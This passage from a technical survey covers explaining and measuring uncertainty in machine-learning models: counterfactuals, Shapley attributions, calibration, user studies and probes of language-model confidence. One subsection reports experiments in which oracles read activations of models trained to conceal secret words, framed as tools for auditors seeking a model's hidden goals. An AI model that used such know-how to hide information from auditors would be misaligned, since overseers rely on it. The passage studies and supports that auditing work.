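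A CLUE shows how to change an input so that the model becomes more certain, not how to get a loan. If the refused applicant's income were −0.2 instead of 0.2, the entropy would fall from 0.956 to 0.749 bits, because the refusal would be clearer. An ordinary counterfactual would instead raise the income to just above 0.45, where the model approves the loan but is least certain. Antorán and colleagues' method can include a penalty for changing the prediction, but they left it out of their main experiments.

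A user study also tested whether CLUE helps people anticipate a model's uncertainty. Participants saw one case on which the model was uncertain and a similar one on which it was certain, then guessed whether the model would be certain about a third. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE had generated the certain case, 62% when a person had picked it, 62% when it was chosen at random, and 53% when it came from a single step along the gradient. The gradient explanations therefore seem to have helped less than random cases. Each method had only ten participants, all graduate students in machine learning, but CLUE's lead is large.

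CLUE's explanations depend on the quality of the generative model. When Antorán and colleagues used a weak one, the counterfactuals included changes that were unrelated to the classifier's uncertainty and arose only because the generator could not reproduce the original input. An input may also have several good counterfactuals. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (Ley, Bhatt and Weller, 2021) presents versions of CLUE that return a varied set of them or summarise the pattern across many inputs.

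Antorán and colleagues suggest explaining a model's prediction when the model is confident and explaining its uncertainty when it is not. An uncertain prediction may depend heavily on chance details of training, such as the random starting weights, and any explanation of that prediction may too.

### Prediction sets and several outputs

Conformal prediction sets need explaining too. With the threshold of 0.65, the refused applicant's set was {repay, default}. An income below about 0.14 would shrink the set to {default}, and an income above about 0.76 would shrink it to {repay}. If the applicant raised their income to 0.46, they would get the loan, but the set would still contain both outcomes.

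The Shapley rule can also divide the size of the set. If the threshold stays at 0.65, the set contains two outcomes in every row of the table above except the one where only debt is known. Income's share is therefore +0.5 outcomes and debt's is −0.5. These shares are crude because the size of a set is always a whole number.

For numerical predictions, conformal methods return an interval. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues, 2025) attributes the interval's width, or either end of it, to the features. Someone planning for floods, for example, may care most about the upper end of the interval for a river's level. The method trains and calibrates a new model for every subset of features, which means 4,096 models for a bicycle-rental dataset with 12 features, or fewer if the orders in which features are added are sampled. On data about the strength of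 concrete, the features that mattered most for the width differed from those that mattered most for the prediction. In the simplest conformal method every interval has the same width, so attributing the width can't explain why one case is more uncertain than another. Il Idrissi and colleagues leave prediction sets to future work, but they point to ConformaSight, an existing tool that explains the size and coverage of sets by altering features.

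When a model predicts several related outcomes, explaining the uncertainty of each one separately can miss features that affect how the outcomes are related. Suppose the lender predicts whether a borrower will pay in January and in February, with a probability of 0.5 for each. The joint entropy is 2 bits if the two payments are independent, but 1 bit if the borrower always pays either both or neither. The entropy for each month is 1 bit in both cases. A feature that distinguishes these two kinds of borrower therefore gets a zero share of each month's uncertainty, but can account for 1 bit of the joint uncertainty.

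Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, therefore calculate three attributions:

- one for each output alone
- one for each output given the outputs before it
- one for all outputs together

They proved that a feature's shares of the second kind add up to its joint share. The sum of its separate shares minus its joint share measures how much the feature strengthens the dependence between outputs. In a model of bicycle rentals over eight two-hour periods, the morning temperature on one weekend day reduced the uncertainty of the whole forecast and strongly increased the dependence between periods. Looking at each period separately would not have revealed the increased dependence.

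### Testing uncertainty attributions

Researchers have tested these methods in so many different ways that their results are hard to compare. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, propose a common framework with six kinds of metric, two of which come in two versions, making eight metrics in all:

| Property | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
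| Correctness | Feature flipping | How uncertainty changes as the evaluator replaces the top-ranked features |
| Consistency | Repeatability (cosine and rank versions) | Agreement between repeated runs on one input |
| Continuity | Relative input stability | The largest change in the attribution after a small change to the input |
| Compactness | Complexity | Whether the attribution is spread over many features |
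| Conveyance | Relative rank improvement | Whether a feature moves up the ranking when its value becomes abnormal |
| Conveyance | Uncertainty conveyance similarity (cosine and rank versions) | Agreement with a linear approximation of how the model's randomness should affect the attribution |

Conveyance is a new property under which an attribution should reflect a feature that has deliberately been made a source of uncertainty. For tabular data, the test sets one feature to four standard deviations above its mean and computes (old rank − new rank) / old rank. A feature that moves from fourth place to first scores 0.75, and one that falls from first to third scores −2.

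They applied the framework to attributions built from an ensemble, meaning several versions of one model. The method computes an ordinary attribution for each version and takes the variance of each feature's share across versions as that feature's contribution to the uncertainty. On a wine-quality dataset, Integrated Gradients and two similar methods scored about 0.7 on relative rank improvement, SHAP about −0.5 and LIME about −2. Someone who looked only at stability would have chosen SHAP, which had the best relative input stability, but its rankings of the features in repeated runs were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.01. On images of handwritten digits, every method had a negative rank improvement, which could mean that the attributions were poor or that the test does not suit images.

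The two kinds of conveyance metric were almost uncorrelated, so even one property needs more than one test. Feature flipping is also flawed, because replacing a value can produce an unfamiliar input and so add uncertainty. The poor results for SHAP and LIME apply to this ensemble method, where their random sampling adds variance unrelated to the model. These results do not count against InfoSHAP, which Schiller and colleagues did not test. None of the eight metrics measures whether an attribution helps a person.

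### A medical method

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, build the explanation into the uncertainty estimate. Their method, egRUE, adds a decoder that tries to reconstruct the input from the features the network has extracted for its prediction. The uncertainty is

u(x) = Σ over j of w(j) × |x(j) − x̂(j)|

where x̂ is the reconstruction and w(j) is feature j's share in an ordinary attribution of the prediction. Each term of the sum is that feature's uncertainty attribution. In one case the model wrongly predicted lung cancer, with an uncertainty of 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the feature "smoker". An oncologist commented that a yes-or-no answer was not enough and that doctors would need to know how much the man smoked.

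Wang and colleagues tested egRUE on health records for lung cancer (17,464 people) and colorectal cancer (20,689), on 109,309 retinal scans and on 17,092 images of blood cells. The correlation between the estimated uncertainty and the model's actual loss was 0.69 for lung cancer, 0.60 for colorectal cancer, 0.44 for the retinal scans and 0.55 for the blood cells. Plain entropy came close on lung cancer, at 0.68, and did better on colorectal cancer, at 0.70. The advantage of egRUE was clearer on images, especially in recognising those from a different source than the training data.

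Five medical experts also judged predictions about blood cells. When they saw only the uncertainty score, they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 answers. Seeing the explanation tended to raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. For wrong predictions with low uncertainty, the effect was mixed, and in four answers the explanation made the expert more confident in a mistake. Doctors most need a warning about these predictions, but an explanation of a low uncertainty score cannot easily provide one.

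### The estimate beneath the attribution

An uncertainty attribution can only be as good as the estimate it divides up. Reconstruction error mainly measures how unfamiliar an input is. If a decoder reproduced the refused applicant's two figures perfectly, egRUE's uncertainty estimate would be zero, although people with those figures default about 62% of the time.

Entropy computed from a single model also fails to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose two models fit the lender's records equally well. Both have a weight of −1 on debt, but one has a weight of 0 on income and the other a weight of 4. Averaging their probabilities and attributing the entropy gives +0.033 bits for income and −0.073 for debt, almost the same as for the single model. Attributing only the part of the entropy that comes from the models' disagreement gives +0.027 for income and almost exactly 0 for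 debt. Most of income's share is therefore epistemic, and more records that show how income affects repayment could reduce it.

Watson and colleagues use ensembles in this way when they want separate attributions, and acknowledge that the split is disputed. Tests of this split have been discouraging. Mucsányi and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), compared aleatoric estimates for images with disagreement among human annotators, and found that the standard entropy-based estimators did worse than their theory suggests. De Jong and colleagues, in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), varied the amount of training data in one experiment and the number of wrong labels in another. Aleatoric estimates rose with the number of wrong labels, as they should, but they also changed substantially with the amount of data, and epistemic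 estimates changed substantially with the number of wrong labels. According to *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), no current method fully avoids this problem.

Ensembles can also miss an error that all their members share. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) show that under squared error, epistemic uncertainty is the sum of the variance of the answers that the data leave plausible and the squared distance between their mean and the model's prediction. Suppose the records make a borrower's repayment probability equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5, but an overly simple model predicts 0.7. The variance is 0.01 and the squared distance is 0.09, so a method that measures only the variance misses nine-tenths of the uncertainty. They tested 17 methods on 13 partly synthetic datasets for which they could calculate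 the true values, and most tracked the variance more closely than the total. An attribution built on such a method would leave out the features responsible for the shared error.

Even with a correct estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the lender may not know what to do. In *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, Nodet and George (2026) point out that uncertainty about the underlying pattern can arise because nearby training cases are scarce or because they are noisy, and they develop a separate estimator for each cause. If cases are scarce, the lender should collect more records of similar borrowers. If the records are noisy, correcting wrong labels or recording another feature, such as length of employment, may help more.

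## How uncertain explanations themselves are

An attribution is an estimate and can be wrong, whether it explains a prediction or the uncertainty of one. Explainers such as LIME and SHAP use random samples, so two runs can give different attributions. Retraining can produce an equally accurate model that relies on different features. The explainer may also measure something other than what its user wants to know. Larger samples make repeated runs more consistent, but they don't help determine whether another model would give the same explanation or whether the explainer suits the question.

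### Random sampling

The refused applicant's shares of +0.4 for income and −0.9 for debt were calculated as if the lender knew the average income and debt exactly. SHAP software usually fills in unknown features from a random sample of past records, often 100. In standardised units, the average income in a sample of 100 has a standard deviation of 1/√100 = 0.1. Income's share is 2 × (0.2 − sample average), so its standard deviation is 0.2. The share would fall between roughly 0 and +0.8 in about 95% of runs, and income would rank above debt in about one run in 80.

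With 400 records, the standard deviation of the share falls to 0.1. The variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of independent records, so the standard deviation falls only with the square root of that number. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many records, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed versions of LIME and SHAP that report this error. Their methods, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, describe the model's output on each altered copy z of the input as

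f(z) = φ · z + e

where φ is the list of attributions and e is the misfit between the model and the linear explanation. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution for each attribution. Its centre is the usual LIME or SHAP answer, and its spread gives a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the attribution with 95% probability if the assumptions hold.

If the lender adopted a more complicated model, 100 altered copies might give income a coefficient of 0.30 ± 0.10 and length of employment 0.25 ± 0.10. These intervals overlap, so the order of the two features may be due to chance. If the coefficients stayed the same, the intervals would still overlap at 400 copies (±0.05) but not at 2,500 (±0.02). Slack and colleagues derived a formula that uses a small first batch to predict how many copies are needed. For images of the digit 4, the number needed at the stricter levels of precision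 ranged from 200 to 20,000, so no single default would suit every input.

The intervals were tested by computing them from 100 copies and checking how often they contained the answer from 10,000 copies. Depending on the dataset, BayesLIME's 95% intervals contained it in 91% to 97% of cases, and BayesSHAP's in 88% to 98%. This test compares each explainer with itself on a larger sample and holds the model fixed, so the intervals leave out any variation from retraining. They also do not show whether the linear explanation is good, because the interval shrinks toward zero as the number of copies grows, while the misfit e remains. BayesLIME reports the misfit separately, so a user who looks only at the interval could place too much confidence in a poor explanation.

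*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed how much ordinary SHAP explanations vary between runs. In one example, a model rejected a loan application with high confidence, and the first SHAP run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the three main reasons. A second run on the same model and application ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers with ten features, the top feature for one neural network differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. The attributions barely changed, but several features had similar shares, so small changes reordered them. This matters because people usually read an explanation as a ranking.

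Replacing the random records with a few cluster averages can make the runs agree, but it changes the reference and therefore the quantity that SHAP estimates. In 89% of comparisons for a decision tree on the same data, the top three features computed with cluster averages differed from those computed with all the records by more than the study's baseline for disagreement. With random samples, this happened in 6% of comparisons. Explanations can therefore be repeatable but consistently far from the intended one. Explanations were generally less stable for uncertain predictions, but several kinds of model showed the opposite on the 45,000 borrowers, so a confident prediction does not guarantee a stable explanation.

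### Retraining the model

The two models in the previous section fit the lender's records equally well, but one has a weight of 0 on income and the other a weight of 4. Income's share for the refused applicant is 0 in the first model and +0.8 in the second. An interval computed from either model alone would not reveal this difference, however many samples it used.

Hwang and colleagues compared the two sources of variation by changing either the random seed for training or the seed for SHAP's sample. Retraining usually changed the explanations more on the two small datasets, which had 392 and 988 records, and resampling changed them more on the two with about 45,000. This is probably because models trained on more data differ less from one another. The comparison is approximate because the seed did not control all of SHAP's internal randomness.

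Correlated features make the problem worse, since a model can rely on either of them with little loss of accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that, across 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds, the ranking was unstable for 23% of feature pairs, and the order of the worst pair was close to random. In simulations, instability grew with correlation, and a consensus over about 25 models largely removed it. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that different kinds of accurate model can give systematically different attributions. Retraining only one kind would not reveal these differences.

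Whether variation in explanations between models counts as error depends on the question. An applicant who asks why the lender's model refused them needs an explanation of that model, and what another model might have done is irrelevant. A researcher who wants to know which features predict default should look at explanations from the whole range of models. A consensus attribution helps the researcher, but it may not describe the lender's model.

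Explanations in mechanistic interpretability are also uncertain. Researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of a network's components that produces a particular behaviour. They choose the components by averaging importance scores over sample inputs, but *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that they seldom report how uncertain the resulting circuit is. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that circuits change both when researchers draw new examples of the same kind and when they rephrase the prompts. A better estimator substantially reduced the first effect. More data would not remove the second, because differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits in the network. There may therefore be no single circuit that explains how a model performs a task that people can phrase in many ways.

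### Whether the explainer measures the right thing

Two exact SHAP calculations on the same model can also give different results. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways to fill in a feature that SHAP treats as unknown. The marginal version draws its value from the whole population, while the conditional version draws it from people who share the known features. The two versions give the same results when the features are independent.

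Suppose the lender's applicants have normally distributed incomes and debts with a correlation of 0.5. The marginal version still gives +0.4 for income and −0.9 for debt. In the conditional version, the expected income given a debt of 0.9 is 0.45, so the expected score is 2 × 0.45 − 0.9 = 0. The expected debt given an income of 0.2 is 0.1, so the expected score is 0.3. Averaging over both orders gives income ½ × [0.3 + (−0.5 − 0)] = −0.1 and debt −0.4. Income now counts against the applicant because it is low for someone with that much debt. Neither calculation has sampling error, so the lender has to choose between them by deciding which question it wants to answer.

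Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5, and a proof that no attribution method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements. They conclude that every method depends on assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions in studies. An uncertainty interval around an attribution holds only under the method's assumptions.

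### Recalibrating the model first

Many explainers hide parts of an input and record how the predicted probability changes, so if the probabilities are unreliable, the explanation may be too. In *Calibrate to Interpret*, Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) tested this on image classifiers of several designs, trained on three datasets (everyday objects, food and birds). They recalibrated each classifier and compared its explanations before and after, using 2,500 images per dataset. One of their two recalibration methods was temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities.

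Recalibration changed the results of two explainers that hide parts of the image, RISE and Meaningful Perturbation, much more than those of two gradient methods. After recalibration, Meaningful Perturbation's maps were smoother, and hiding the pixels it ranked highest made the model's confidence fall faster. The small effect on gradients is expected, because in a model with two outcomes, temperature scaling multiplies every feature's gradient by the same number and so leaves their relative importance unchanged. Scafarto and colleagues left out three other methods whose results had changed little in early experiments, and did not test LIME or SHAP.

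Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, found that calibrating a model on ordinary inputs isn't enough, because explainers query it on altered ones. They proved that, under the usual logarithmic loss,

v(S) = D + I(S) − CE(S)

where v(S) is the improvement in the model's predictions when it sees the features in S and the explainer alters the rest. D measures how far the prediction with every feature altered is from the true frequencies of the outcomes, I(S) is the information that the model's output carries about the outcome, and CE(S) is the calibration error on the altered inputs. Miscalibration there makes useful features look less important.

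Standard temperature scaling sometimes made calibration on altered inputs worse. For one network trained on credit data, it raised the largest calibration error on such inputs from 0.48 to 0.60. Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX, uses a different temperature for each level of alteration and reduced the error to 0.05. It also made LIME and SHAP less sensitive to tiny changes in the input. On electricity price data, Decker and colleagues removed the three features that SHAP ranked highest and retrained the model. The loss rose by 33% when SHAP ranked the features with ReCalX and by 24% when it ranked them without ReCalX.

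This retraining test shows which features are useful for prediction, but the original model may rely on different ones. The theoretical support for explanations of single predictions is also weak. Decker and colleagues bound the mean squared error of such an explanation by 2 × CE + √(8 ln(1/δ)), with probability 1 − δ. At 95% probability, the second term alone is 4.9. Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so their mean squared error cannot exceed 4 even without the bound.

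### Choosing the type of explanation

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, propose using a prediction's uncertainty to decide what kind of explanation to give:

- If epistemic uncertainty is high, withhold the usual explanation and say that the model lacks relevant training data.
- If epistemic uncertainty is low but aleatoric uncertainty is high, give a counterfactual.
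- If both are low, give a feature attribution.

Where outcomes are mixed, a case with the opposite outcome is likely to be nearby, so the counterfactual requires only a small change. Attributions should be more stable where the outcomes are well separated. Most of the refused applicant's uncertainty was aleatoric, so the lender would offer a counterfactual as long as the epistemic part was below its chosen limit.

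On ten tabular datasets, Zhu and colleagues compared aleatoric uncertainty with the distance to the nearest training record with a different outcome. With one uncertainty estimate, the rank correlation was negative on every dataset, from −0.45 to −0.89. With the common entropy estimate from an ensemble, it ranged from −0.69 to +0.30. SHAP explanations were usually less stable when aleatoric uncertainty was higher, though not on every dataset. A rule based on aleatoric uncertainty therefore depends on separating it from epistemic uncertainty, which current methods do poorly.

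The evidence for withholding explanations is mainly examples, such as an outlier in a dataset about glass, and Zhu and colleagues did not test whether people found the chosen explanations more useful. Their counterfactuals are real training records, so the lender would show applicants a past borrower's figures. A lender legally required to explain its refusals might be unable to withhold an explanation.

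### How well activation oracles know when they are right

The calibration of an attribution is hard to check because nobody knows the true answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task with a known answer. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. An auditor might use one to look for something a model is hiding, but the oracle's answers come with no measure of confidence.

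The researchers used models that had learned to give hints about one of 20 secret words without writing the word itself. They recorded a model's activations while it processed a prompt such as "Hint me", added them to the oracle's activations, and asked the oracle for the word. The oracle never saw the model's text. Combining 20 words, 100 prompts and three questions gave 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. The four oracles had 8 to 27 billion weights and came from the Qwen and Gemma families. Depending on the oracle and the method, the oracles' answers were right on 17% to 65% of samples, compared with 5% for guessing among the 20 words.

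The table gives the range of results across the four oracles. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the confidence is uninformative.

| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
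| Probability of the written answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" when asked for confidence | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| A number from 0 to 100 written by the oracle | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

Scoring the listed candidates gave the highest accuracy on every oracle and best separated right answers from wrong ones. Most wrong free-text answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", which take probability away from the true word. On the same samples, scoring the candidates found the secret word in a third to a half of cases. The oracle's output probabilities therefore contained information that was missing from its written answer.

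When the oracle had to answer freely, agreement among 20 samples was the most reliable measure. Agreement depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are. Five secret words with known answers were enough to tune the temperature. With more labelled examples, rescaling the probability of the written answer worked about as well and needed only one answer instead of 20.

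The oracles' stated confidence did not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. One oracle output "100" on almost every sample, and another was on average more confident when it was wrong. For a correct and a wrong answer about the word "blue", the oracle stated 100% confidence in both, while agreement among samples gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one.

An auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal has no list of candidate answers and no labelled examples. If the auditor made a list that lacked the true answer, scoring it would still rank a wrong answer first. In that situation, Torrielli and colleagues recommend sampling 20 answers at the default temperature and checking those with the highest agreement first. All four oracles were trained with the same recipe, so the methods may rank differently on other oracles.

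### Do confidence scores or explanations help people more?

A person using a model has to decide when to accept its advice. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then choose whether to keep their own prediction or use the model's. Participants who saw the model's confidence relied on the model more when its confidence was above 80%, as they should have. But their final accuracy did not improve, probably because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people.

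A second experiment presented Shapley values as bar charts instead. Participants did not adjust their reliance to the model's confidence, and their accuracy did not improve. Only nine people saw the explanations, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

More recent experiments suggest that the answer depends on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Seeing an explanation as well raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%. In a second study, 100 people worked on similar puzzles, and neither probabilities nor explanations significantly improved on the model's answer alone.

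The third study used logic questions from a law school admission test, with 80 participants and a model that was right 60% of the time:

| Help shown | People's accuracy | Wrong advice corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

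One likely reason for the difference is that readers can check a written argument against the question, but cannot easily check a description of a visual pattern. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) supports this. In its question-answering experiment, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching to the AI's answer by 12%, while the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched. Even in the law test, people with the best explanations left more than half of the model's errors uncorrected.

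Explanations can also improve results merely because they make people accept more advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. People's opinions of explanations are a poor guide to the effect explanations have. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users welcomed explanations and spent more time looking at them, but did not accept significantly more or less advice.

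The effect of showing uncertainty depends on how designers present it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment with a language model's answers. Marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more without helping them find its errors. A single rating for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Marking uncertainty on the relations stated in an answer led people to check fewer outside sources, perhaps because the markings seemed like a substitute for checking. *Show me the evidence* (2026), which reports a fact-checking experiment, found that people were more confident in their decisions when the AI expressed high certainty, but by less than half a point on a seven-point scale.

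Combining uncertainty with explanation can still falsely reassure people. In the blood cell test from *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, the experts who became more confident in a wrong prediction said the explanation matched their own reasons for doubt.

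## Reading a language model's confidence from its internal activations

The lender estimates its model's uncertainty from outside, by refitting the model or comparing it with past cases. A language model may already compute something similar internally. If its activations differ depending on whether its answer is right, an interpretability method that finds this difference also provides an uncertainty estimate. There was a hint of this in the previous section, where the activation oracles' output probabilities contained more information than their written answers.

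### Four measures of confidence

Token entropy measures how unpredictable a language model's next token (a word or word fragment) is. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. If "Canberra" and "The" (as in "The capital is Canberra") each have a probability of 0.5, the token entropy is 1 bit, even though both lead to the same answer. Semantic entropy corrects for this because it is calculated over groups of sampled answers that have the same meaning. If eight of ten samples mean Canberra and two mean Sydney, the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits. If all ten mean Sydney, it is 0, even though the answer is wrong.

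Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model gives when asked how sure it is. Kumaran (2026) points out in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that it is the only measure of confidence users can get for many commercial models.

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict whether an answer is correct. It often has the same form as the lender's model, but its inputs are thousands of activations from one layer instead of income and debt. Training sets the weights using answers already marked right or wrong. These weights define a direction, and the further the activations lie along it, the higher the predicted probability that the answer is correct.

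### How well probes detect wrong answers

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion weights. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and recorded the activations at the end of correct and incorrect answers. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. For Qwen2-7B it was 0.94, compared with 0.52 for token entropy, 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.64 for another common measure, the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether the answer is correct.

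This advantage disappeared on ordinary questions. On three standard datasets, the probability of "true" scored 0.93 to 0.95, and a method based on activations scored 0.91 to 0.97. Misconceptions differ because the model gives the wrong answer a high probability, so no measure based on output probabilities can flag it.

The signal in the activations was geometrically simple. Cho and colleagues needed only two to eight dimensions, out of at least 768, to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Within those dimensions, they measured how far an activation lay from the average for correct answers (d₁) and from the average for incorrect answers (d₂), and computed

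confidence = e^(−d₁) / (e^(−d₁) + e^(−d₂))

An activation at distance 1 from the average for correct answers and 2 from the average for incorrect answers gets a confidence of 0.73. This rule came within 0.02 AUROC of a trained probe. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, the researchers steered Qwen2-7B by adding multiples of the direction to its activations while it answered new questions. The error rate was 61% at the most negative multiple and 52% at the most positive. Steering along a random direction changed the error rate by less than one percentage point.

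Probes transferred poorly between datasets. When Cho and colleagues trained a probe only on TruthfulQA, its average AUROC on the three standard datasets was 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several datasets together raised this to 0.73 to 0.91 for instruction-tuned models. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that in Qwen and Llama models, the correctness directions for three kinds of question were nearly perpendicular, with cosines below 0.16 in absolute value (0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction). These models may therefore have several task-specific signals of correctness and no general one, which could explain the poor transfer.

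Cho and colleagues also gave the models prepared answers. A probe that recognises a prepared wrong answer may not catch a model's own mistakes, and results on models' own answers are weaker. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activations recorded just before Gemma 3 27B gave an answer predicted the answer's correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for its calibrated output probabilities.

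It is also hard to tell from a probe's score alone how much the probe adds to measures that are easier to obtain. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the information available from a model's output into one strong baseline. Adding activations to it raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. Some probes' scores may partly reflect how hard the question is. According to *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), activations early in a model's reasoning add little to a baseline that includes question difficulty when answers to different questions are compared, but they still help to distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

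### Paths through the layers

Most probes use the activations at a single layer. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog et al., 2026) instead uses the path the activations take to their final state. In each layer, a component called an MLP adds a vector to a running total. The paper describes the path with eleven features, one of which is the length of the running total divided by the summed lengths of the additions so far. This ratio is 1 for a straight path and close to 0 if the additions cancel out. A simple linear classifier then combines the features with the probability of the chosen answer.

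The experiments covered nine models with 3 to 72 billion weights and five multiple-choice datasets. Each method was scored by the error rate when a model answers only the questions with the highest confidence, averaged over every possible cut-off. Using the path features gave a lower average error than using the answer's probability alone in 41 of the 45 pairs of model and dataset. The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-3B on general-knowledge questions, where the average error fell from 50.5% to 28.7%.

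A larger classifier with access to all the activations was sometimes much better. For Llama-3.1-8B on a summarisation task, it reduced the average error from 42.2% to 13.0%, compared with 21.1% for the path features. But the path features show in which layers errors develop. In Qwen2.5-14B, errors on the summarisation task tended to involve an unusually large change near the last layer, while errors in reading comprehension involved a sideways drift in the middle layers. Eusebi and colleagues had to fit a new classifier for each model and dataset.

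### How little steering changes an answer

Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, measure uncertainty by how much they must change the activations before the answer changes. They compare this to finding the smallest adversarial change, but they alter the network's internal state instead of its input. Using a tool that estimates which words an activation makes more likely later, they find the word that ranks first most often across the last ten layers. They then steer the activations towards and away from that word with increasing strength, from 1% to 50% of the activation's length, and record the smallest strength that changes the answer's meaning.

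Correct answers withstood stronger steering than wrong ones, on average, in all 15 combinations of three models and five datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, the average was 15.1% for correct answers and 4.7% for wrong ones. However, the method detected errors with an AUROC of only 0.56 to 0.75, and token entropy alone did better in 11 of the 15 combinations. Using both together helped on most datasets but lowered the AUROC for all three models on medical questions.

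Komanduri and colleagues also trained models on facts about chosen subjects. Llama's accuracy on those subjects rose from 11.1% to 55.4%, and the steering strength needed to change its newly correct answers rose from 4.0% to 7.2%. This suggests that learning a fact makes the answer more stable. But greater stability is not always a sign of new knowledge. For Qwen2.5-7B, the steering strength needed also rose on subjects left out of the training, from 3.0% to 4.6%, although accuracy on them barely changed.

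### Tracing the circuit for stated confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the components that make models state high confidence in wrong answers. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B and proceeded as follows:

1. Ask the model a factual question. In a separate step, ask it to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 99.
2. For each wrong answer, make a second prompt that contains the true answer instead and is otherwise identical. In one example, the model had called Henry Feilden an architect, and the second prompt called him a politician.
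3. Compute a confidence score from the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The score is the average logit for six high ratings (70 to 99) minus the average for six low ones (0 to 30).
4. Select the cases in which inserting the true answer sharply lowered this score.
5. For each connection between components, multiply the change in the sending component's output between the two prompts by the gradient of the score at the receiving end. As in Integrated Gradients, the gradient is an average over steps from one prompt to the other.
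6. Keep the 3,000 connections that matter most as the circuit, and test what happens with only these connections or without them.

The circuit contained less than 0.6% of all connections, but keeping only these connections reproduced more than 85% of the difference in score between the two prompts. Removing them cut the score by 74% to 79%. Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers, and at least eight of the top ten were the same across datasets.

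A control experiment on Qwen suggests that the drop in confidence after inserting the true answer had little to do with the answer being true. The confidence score fell by 8.5 points when the researchers inserted the true answer, by 7.7 for a plausible wrong answer and by 8.7 for an irrelevant phrase of similar length. The circuit therefore seems to raise confidence in whatever answer the model gave, correct or not. The circuit also shared only about three of its top ten components with the one that retrieves the facts.

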